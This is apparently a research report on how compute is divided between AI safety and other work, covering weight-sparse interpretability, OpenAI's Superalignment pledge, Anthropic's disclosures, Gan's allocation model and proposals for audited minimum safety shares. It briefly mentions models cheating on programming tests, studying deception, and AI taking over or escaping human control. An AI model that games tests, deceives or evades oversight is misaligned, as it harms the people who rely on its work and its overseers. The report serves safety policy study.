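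Sparse weights speed up only two of the three multiplications in each training step, which are all about the same size. They speed up running the network forwards and passing the error signals back, but not calculating the corrections to the weights, which multiplies two tables of mostly nonzero numbers. Even if the first two multiplications took no time, training would be only three times as fast. Calculating fewer of the corrections might raise this limit, but Gao's group chose to spend its time on new experiments instead of rewriting its software.

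Better software or chips could reduce the multiple, though not to one. A chip for scattered weights needs wiring that can connect any weight to any arithmetic unit, which takes up space. Gao and colleagues conclude that such a chip could never match the density of one built for ordinary matrices. This supports the objection to Hooker that hardware is partly a matter of physics, since weight-sparse models would be at a disadvantage even if companies had made chips for them.

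Gao's group would like to build readable models as capable as GPT-3. If the multiple stayed the same, training one would take 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Four H100s would need more than 600 years to reach the lower figure. The 1.7 million H100s that Epoch AI attributed to OpenAI at the end of 2025 could reach it in about 13 hours, and the higher figure in five and a half days. OpenAI could therefore train such a model if it made the work a priority, but a university could not.

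An option that needs less computing power is to train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one and learn to translate between their activations. In an early test, the group changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write the other type. The researchers suggest using this method only for a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception.

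### Does computing explain which agendas thrive?

The three main machine-learning conferences accepted 657 papers on interpretability and 27 on agent foundations, a theoretical field that needs little computing, so the cost of computing alone does not explain which safety research thrived. Access to companies' large computers does not fully explain interpretability's success either, because much of the work uses small models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) compared OpenAI's released sparse model with Pythia-70m, an ordinary model with 70 million weights that can run on a laptop. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of the ordinary model.

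Both subjects are cheap to start, so interpretability's advantage in jobs and testable results explains the gap better than computing does.

Computing has more influence within interpretability. Training a sparse autoencoder consists mostly of multiplying large, dense matrices, and training Gemma Scope's autoencoders used about 51% of the TPU's theoretical speed in the example above. In a weight-sparse model, most of the arithmetic involves zeros. Autoencoders have attracted far more research, which is consistent with the hardware lottery. But they would probably have been more popular on any chip, because they can explain models that people already use, which weight-sparse training cannot do directly.

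### When AI does the mathematics

Theoretical research may now be starting to depend on large computers. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Mathematicians outside the company could not use the model for their own problems.

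Even with the same model, a richer group can make more attempts. If a proof is in a formal language, a computer can check it, so researchers can run the model many times and keep any proof that passes. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of finding at least one valid proof is about 5% with five attempts, 63% with 100 and more than 99% with 500.

AI helps most with safety theory when somebody has already stated the problem precisely. Much of the difficulty in agent foundations is finding the right definitions, for example of what it means to reason well about a world that contains the reasoner. No program can check whether a definition captures the right idea, so a person has to judge each suggestion, and 500 suggestions may be more of a burden than a help. AI will probably make it much easier to prove results in safety theory before it makes it much easier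 to choose what to prove. During that period, a good theorist with a publicly available model could still compete.

### Public and donated resources

Outsiders have several ways to get computing or access to models, and each suits different research.

| Source | What it provides | Size | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot, United States | Computing and other AI resources | About 900 teams and educators in two and a half years | The permanent programme is still taking shape |
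| ACCESS, United States | Time on shared research computers | More than 2,000 institutions | Current funding award ends in 2027 |
| Alignment Project, Britain | Grants and cloud computing | £15 million at its launch in 2025 | Applicants compete for a fixed sum |
| National Deep Inference Fabric, United States | Remote access to the inside of large models | $9 million from the NSF | Open-weight models only |
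| Anthropic's pilot | Summaries of how people use Claude | Three research groups | No raw conversations |

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is the main American attempt to give academics the computing they lack. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead. That is about a thousandth of the $34.5 billion in debt financing Anthropic's TPUs. Trišović and Sivaloganathan note that Congress has not given NAIRR a permanent legal basis.

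Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at the universities with the most research activity made up about 71% of users of the shared national computers and used about three quarters of the computing time. Sharing computers therefore does not automatically give access to the researchers with the fewest resources. ACCESS tries to help newcomers by approving small requests quickly and reserving competitive review for large ones.

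The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project with money from governments, charities and companies. The project offers grants of up to £1 million and cloud computing from Amazon, so successful applicants can get both salaries and computing from one programme. Applicants to NAIRR and ACCESS mostly have to find money for salaries elsewhere.

The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University, lets researchers study open models that are too large for their own hardware. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, so a researcher would need eleven GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the model. The service keeps large models loaded on shared GPUs. A researcher sends it a short program that names the activations to read or change, and gets back the results. This works well for interpretability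 research but does not help with private models.

Companies also give researchers credits for their cloud services and models. Credits can pay for evaluations or debate experiments, but credits for a closed model don't provide access to its weights. In Trišović and Sivaloganathan's data, researchers whose papers acknowledged donated hardware or supercomputer time were more likely to modify a model and to use open weights, though they too may have chosen the support that suited their plans. Cloud credits were not associated with greater use of AI overall.

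### Anthropic's data-access pilot

In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups study how people use its models. Anthropic (2026) describes the participants as a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, the organisation that evaluates frontier models. They analysed about 250,000 conversations without reading any of them:

1. A researcher wrote a question, such as what kind of guidance the user wanted.
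2. Claude answered it for every conversation.
3. Anthropic's software grouped the answers into categories.
4. After a legal and privacy review, the researcher received the categories and the percentage of conversations in each.

Anthropic could review the results only for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and details that would help people misuse the models. It agreed that the groups could publish findings it disliked. It altered or removed less than 5% of the categories in each study, and told the researchers which ones and why.

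The Stanford group found that people used Claude for consequential work, such as legal or financial questions, in more than half of conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. Researchers who rely on public collections of conversations could easily miss this, because those collections contain more casual use.

A serious weakness of the method is that a badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong category, and nobody can read the conversations to catch the mistake. Anthropic's own staff refine their questions over several weeks. The outside groups had to practise on a public collection instead, and some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on real Claude conversations. The researchers also depended on Claude to describe its own conversations. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run, and has not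 decided how far to expand it. The pilot gives outsiders evidence they could not get elsewhere, but not the model weights or control over training that much safety research needs.

### Should safety researchers work inside frontier companies?

For some research, the simplest way to get access is to take a job at a frontier company. On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, who had helped persuade CIFAR to fund neural networks in 2004, asked safety-minded researchers to quit those jobs. He concedes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) that insiders have "access to vastly more information and resources than the public does". But he argues that their work doesn't do enough to slow a dangerous race, partly because it can conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

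Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, the Montreal non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. He says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. At $2.50 an hour, $200 million would rent about 9,100 H100s for a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's estimated 1.2 million. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that critics think LawZero's design may arrive too late because matching frontier capabilities costs so much. Bengio says he has a plan to raise billions more.

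In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a detailed case for joining the company. He wanted to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave, and to see how alignment works in practice. He also argued that a frontier company can do things that outsiders cannot, such as sharing credible evidence of danger or setting an example of how to test for it. He thought Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but that a job there could be worth taking even if it did not.

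Carlsmith put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in the double digits and wrote that no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence. He acknowledged that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent, that his colleagues and his shares in the company could distort his judgment, and that people might take his choice as an endorsement. He agreed in advance that he would need Anthropic's approval only for what he wrote about his work there.

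In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton explains why he made the opposite move, from Anthropic to METR. He believes that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, and that the public cannot demand restraint while it can't see what the companies are doing. He says his former colleagues stay because they fear that less conscientious people would replace them.

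Leaving an AI company disrupts some research agendas more than others. A theorist, or someone who studies small open models, can continue at a university or non-profit. Someone who trains Claude to behave well can't continue that work elsewhere. An evaluator gains independence by leaving but needs the company's permission to test unreleased models. Bengio's appeal is therefore easiest to follow for researchers whose work depends least on the companies.

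This does not answer Bengio's main argument, which is that the companies' projects are too dangerous to help at all. If many safety researchers left, a company might find it harder to recruit and to reassure governments, or it might continue with fewer objectors on its staff. Jacob Coxon, who also co-wrote OpenAI's weight-sparse paper, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that some key employees who have stayed at the company agreed in public that the race to build AI could end in disaster. Over 1,000 employees of frontier companies had already signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. Insiders can evidently speak out and keep their jobs, but it is much less clear that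 this changes what their employers build.

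## 2023 to 2026: how AI companies divide computing between safety and other uses

Safety researchers at a frontier company can work on its best models, but they compete with colleagues for its chips. To settle that competition in advance, OpenAI pledged in July 2023 to give its new Superalignment team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, over four years. The team was to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, treats the pledge as a forerunner of current proposals to reserve computing for safety.

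### What happened to OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI's pledge was vague about the amount of compute. It could have meant a fifth of the company's 2023 chips for all four years, or a smaller total in instalments. It also covered only compute that OpenAI had already "secured", which included chips it had ordered as well as those it had. The company's capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If the pledge covered only the chips running at the end of 2023, a fifth of them came to just over 1% of capacity two years later.

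OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported the same month that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for GPUs, and that the team never received close to the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised it. Fortune's sources were anonymous, and outsiders had no usage figures to check their account, but it fits Leike's public complaint.

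John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over the alignment research, then followed Leike to Anthropic three months later. OpenAI later disbanded two other teams with related aims, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in February 2026. Its staff continued to do safety research and went on to produce the weight-sparse models. But OpenAI's promise to the original team had no yearly schedule and no outside check, so it had given the team little protection.

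### Shares of research and shares of everything

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, gives the company's own figures for how much of its research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

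That figure is rough because Anthropic relied on best-effort labels for a single week. A large training run starting that week would have lowered the percentage without reducing the safety teams' computing. For example, if safety uses 6 units out of 100 and a new run adds 50 units, safety's share falls to 4%. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less computing than training frontier models, so the share does not measure the company's whole effort on safety.

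Anthropic's registration statement for its share sale, filed in October 2026, gives dollar figures for all of the company's compute. By Gan's reading, serving paying customers accounted for at most 38% of compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73% or more in that half-year went to research, model development, free users and internal use.

The 6% and the 27% have different denominators, so they can't be added or compared directly. If research took 73% of all compute, the 6% of research compute that went to safety work would be about 4% of the total. Free users and internal use must account for some of the 73%, so the true figure may well be lower. The conversion is rough because one number covers a week of chip use and the other covers six months of spending.

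Estimates for other years also combine safety and capability research. Gan cites Epoch AI's estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about 60% of Anthropic's in 2025.

A small share of a fast-growing total can still be a lot of computing. According to figures Gan cites from the filing, Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, up from $1.39 billion a year earlier. A safety team that kept the same share of this spending would have received four times as much money, while a fixed amount like OpenAI's pledge would have fallen to a quarter of its original share of the total.

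### One pool of chips

In its filing, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves between research, model development, customers and internal use. It also says demand has historically exceeded capacity, which means someone inside the company has to decide which uses get less than they need.

A modest increase in a company's other computing needs can use up most of a small safety allocation. Suppose a company has 100 chips, with 45 serving customers, 50 doing capability research and 5 doing safety research. If customer demand rises by 10%, the company needs another 4.5 chips to serve it. Taking them all from capability research would reduce capability computing by 9%, while taking them all from safety research would reduce safety computing by 90%.

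Safety teams also have a weaker commercial case for keeping their chips. Serving customers brings in revenue immediately, and a capability experiment may lead to next year's product. A safety experiment may prevent a disaster, but an avoided disaster doesn't appear in the company's accounts, and much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. A company can also change an internal allocation within days, while a university grant usually fixes a budget for several years.

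The same flexibility would let a company move chips quickly into safety research. Gan infers from the filing that Anthropic turns away paying business to keep compute for research, and so values that research above the lost revenue. If so, safety teams compete for chips more with capability research than with customers. Anthropic also reports holding some models back, or restricting who could use them at first, to give its safety measures time to catch up. Figures for safety compute do not include the effect of these delays on the company.

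### Why safety and capability research are hard to separate

A company can't report or protect the share of its computing that goes to safety without deciding which work counts. This is difficult because some safety work also improves products. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its behaviour, as a way to make AI do what people want. It later helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT. Similarly, finding out why a model cheats on programming tests makes the next model more trustworthy, but customers will also pay for a model that really solves the problem.

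Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count compute as capability work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower definition so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety and for customers, but they would still rather misclassify harmless work as capability research than capability research as harmless. They think small computing jobs can go in either category, because these jobs make little difference to the total.

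These broad definitions suit a limit on capability research, which a company might try to evade by relabelling its training runs. They work less well for a required minimum of safety research. Much alignment training makes models more useful, so a company could not count it towards the minimum and would have less reason to do it. The company might instead choose work with no commercial value, even if other work would do more for safety.

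### Gan's model of the trade-off

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model of a company that divides its compute between customers, capability research and safety research. The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the standard case, customers get 45% of the compute, capability research 50% and safety research 5%. The period lasts 18 months, and total compute doubles every six months.

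Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. If the accumulated knowledge is *S*, the risk in any month is e^(−*S*) times what it would have been without that knowledge, so adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the risk from then on. Knowledge gained earlier reduces the risk for more of the period.

More computing speeds up this learning, but with diminishing returns. If safety research has a share *s* of all compute, its speed compared with the standard case is

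½ + ½ √(*s* / 5%)

The first half stands for learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as studying models already in use. The second half grows with the square root of the share. Doubling the share from 5% to 10% gives ½ + ½ × 1.41, or 1.21, so learning speeds up by about a fifth. Gan's standard rate of learning then gives these results:

| Safety research's share of compute | Speed of learning | Months needed to halve later risk |
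|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 6.7 |
| 20% | 1.50 | 5.4 |
| 25% | 1.62 | 5.0 |
| 100% | 2.74 | 2.9 |

Capability research has diminishing returns too, since its speed depends on the square root of its compute. If the company halves capability research's share, the work goes at 71% of its former speed. At a constant speed, 18 months of work would then take 25.5 months. But total compute keeps growing while the company is behind schedule:

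1. With compute doubling every six months, its square root doubles every twelve. The research done by month *t* is therefore proportional to 2^(*t*/12) − 1.
2. At full speed, the company finishes at month 18, when this quantity is 2^1.5 − 1, or 1.83.
3. At 71% of the speed, it has to reach 1.83 / 0.71, or about 2.59, which happens at month 22.1.

Halving capability research thus delays the endpoint by about four months. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), argues that because compute keeps growing, a company that accepts a longer delay can do the same research with a smaller share of its chips. A company that stopped capability research for a year would have four times as much compute when it resumed. It could then follow its original schedule, a year late, with 12.5% of its chips instead of 50%, and use the difference for safety or to serve customers.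 This works only if no rival overtakes it in the meantime.

### Who gives up the chips?

Extra chips for safety research must come from customers or from capability research. In one of Gan's examples, customers' share of compute falls from 45% to 35.2%, and safety research's share rises from 5% to 14.8%. Gan assumes diminishing returns for customers too, so they lose about 11.5% of the value of their services during the period. The probability of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, falls from 75% to 58%.

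Better timing adds about as much benefit as a modest change in the share. For the same loss to customers, the company could give safety research 25.8% of its computing until capability is 30% of the way to the endpoint, then return to 5%, which would lower the probability to 52%. Early safety knowledge protects against more of the later risk, and customers lose less early on because the models are worse and the company has fewer chips.

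Taking chips from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new model arrives, but it also delays the point when capability research is no longer needed and half the chips become available for other work. If customers can use those chips immediately, the delay is a large loss to them, and Gan finds that the compute for safety should come from customers' share. If they can't, some should also come from capability research.

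Capability research's current share of computing also matters, because losing one percentage point barely slows research that already has most of the chips. Gan finds that when the share is above 64%, taking chips for safety from capability research sacrifices less than taking them from customers, whatever customers could do with the chips later. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. This suggests taking the chips from capability research. But the figure includes free users and internal use, so capability research's share could be below 64%.

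### How much depends on the assumptions

The model's risk figures are assumptions, not estimates from evidence. The 75% starting risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Gan set the productivity of safety research to match the example's judgement that good regulation could reduce the risk to 40%. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. When Gan starts from a 25% risk instead, the best plan paid for by customers reduces it to about 14%, and the conclusion about who should give up chips stays the same.

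The fraction of learning that needs compute is also a guess, and it determines whether chips are what safety research lacks. If nine tenths of the learning needed no dedicated compute, doubling safety research's share of compute would speed up learning by only 4%. A single formula for all safety research also hides differences between kinds of work. Mathematical theory and debates with human judges are closer to the nine-tenths case, while training weight-sparse models as capable as GPT-3 is at the other extreme.

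Gan also varied the assumptions about how safety research works, to see what a regulator most needs to know before setting the shares. Uncertainty about how productive the research is did little harm, because similar shares worked well regardless. Uncertainty about whether safety work also advances capability did far more harm. With the standard settings, a fixed rule kept catastrophe risk within 0.3 percentage points of the lowest achievable level when safety work had no such side effect, but the gap rose to several points when it did. In this model, the difficulty of separating the two kinds of research therefore makes it harder to choose shares that keep risk low.

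### Minimum shares for safety

Several proposals would require companies to give safety research a minimum share of their resources. The percentages apply to different totals, so a larger percentage does not always mean more computing. In 2024, Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project proposes a minimum of 25% of all compute for safety research and 70% for outside customers, which leaves 5% for capability research.

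| Promise, measurement or proposal | Share | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge, 2023 | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023 |
| Safety work at Anthropic, one week in July 2026 | About 6% | Research compute |
| Call by Bengio and others, 2024 | At least a third | Research budgets |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | 25%, after starting at about 5% | All compute |

The AI Futures Project would make companies publish the results and code of everything they run on the safety chips, so that auditors could check for publication instead of judging whether each experiment was safety or capability research. A company could still use the chips to improve its products, but it would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating compute to safety non-profits.

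The group recommends an initial minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. The government would raise it once the rules seemed to produce more safety progress than capability progress.

A rough estimate using Gan's formula is that cutting capability research from 50% to 5% of compute would postpone the endpoint by about 15 months. But the AI Futures Project assumes that the safety work would also advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. Capability research would then in effect have 10% of compute, which would shorten the delay by about a third, to about 10 months.

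Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives another argument for restricting research compute. METR attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips, and that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once those chips are counted separately. In the underlying model, halving research compute slows software progress by about 27%, close to Gan's 29%. Both numbers depend on the chosen formula, so their agreement is weak evidence.

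### Objections and replies

Companies might keep their best methods off the chips reserved for safety research to avoid publishing them, and safety researchers would then study outdated systems. The AI Futures Project accepts that more publication can make the research less relevant. It would exempt code that reveals a model's design from publication and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions, but each exception makes it easier to hide capability research.

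A company could also disguise capability research as serving customers. It might pay an outside firm to generate training data with the company's models, count the computing as customer use, and then buy the data. The proposal would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' conversations. Auditors with employee-level access would look for violations, and whistleblowers would have legal protection. The rules would need to be revised often because companies would have a strong incentive to find new loopholes.

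Safety teams might also be unable to use so many chips well. A quarter of Anthropic's estimated 1.2 million H100s is 300,000, enough to repeat Gemma Scope's computing in about nine minutes at the speed assumed earlier. Some projects could use computing on this scale, since training a weight-sparse model as capable as GPT-3 would take the same 300,000 chips between three days and a month. But a company can add chips much faster than it can train people to think of good experiments, which is a reason to raise the minimum gradually.

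The AI Futures Project itself thinks fixed safety shares slow AI down at the wrong time. Most of the extra months come while models are relatively weak, but the project considers time more valuable later, when models are more dangerous and can help with safety research. Gan's model favours doing safety work early because its standard version assumes that safety research does not become more productive as models improve. Gan allows that a fast enough rise in productivity would favour later work instead. The disagreement therefore depends on how quickly AI improves safety research, which nobody has measured well.

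The AI Futures Project would ideally limit each company's risk, as estimated by outside experts, to a level such as 1% a month, instead of fixing its compute shares. Companies could then move fast when they had good evidence of safety and slow down when a model misbehaved. But such estimates are subjective, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares are cruder, but they apply to every company equally and are easier to check.

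American limits might let Chinese companies catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to close it if American companies stopped. Chinese companies now learn much from American models and algorithms, so their progress would also slow if these stopped improving. The United States could speed up again if it was about to lose its lead. This reasoning supports a delay of about a year, and even that depends on an uncertain estimate of how much China relies on American progress.

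### Checking the shares

Any required share needs a way to measure it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that this is true of nearly every plan to slow AI, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on chips that nobody was watching. Dean and Larsen describe a system for reporting compute:

1. The company logs every job, including who ran it, on which chips, for how long and with what code or data.
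2. Software and staff sort the jobs into capability research, other research, customer service, safety monitoring and idle time.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capability research. Projects that use more computing are more likely to be chosen.
4. An outside auditor checks the results.

In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical example, capability research falls from 64% to 19% of compute, while customers' share rises from 19% to 51% and other research rises from 4% to 11%. They say companies determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but they think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of all compute, an auditor could easily confirm the fall in capability research but could not tell whether a company had met a 5% minimum for safety.

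In their summary of the proposal, Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capability work at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid progress driven by AI itself) by about a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and they would use the year to arrange something more durable.

Current American policy does not go this far. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models. Internal teams are to ensure that safety controls work, independent auditors are to assess those controls, and a committee of each company's board is to oversee the results. Gan points out that the accord sets aside no computing for safety work and leaves open who would have to give up chips for it. A company can therefore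 meet its commitments while reassigning its safety researchers' chips to the next training run.
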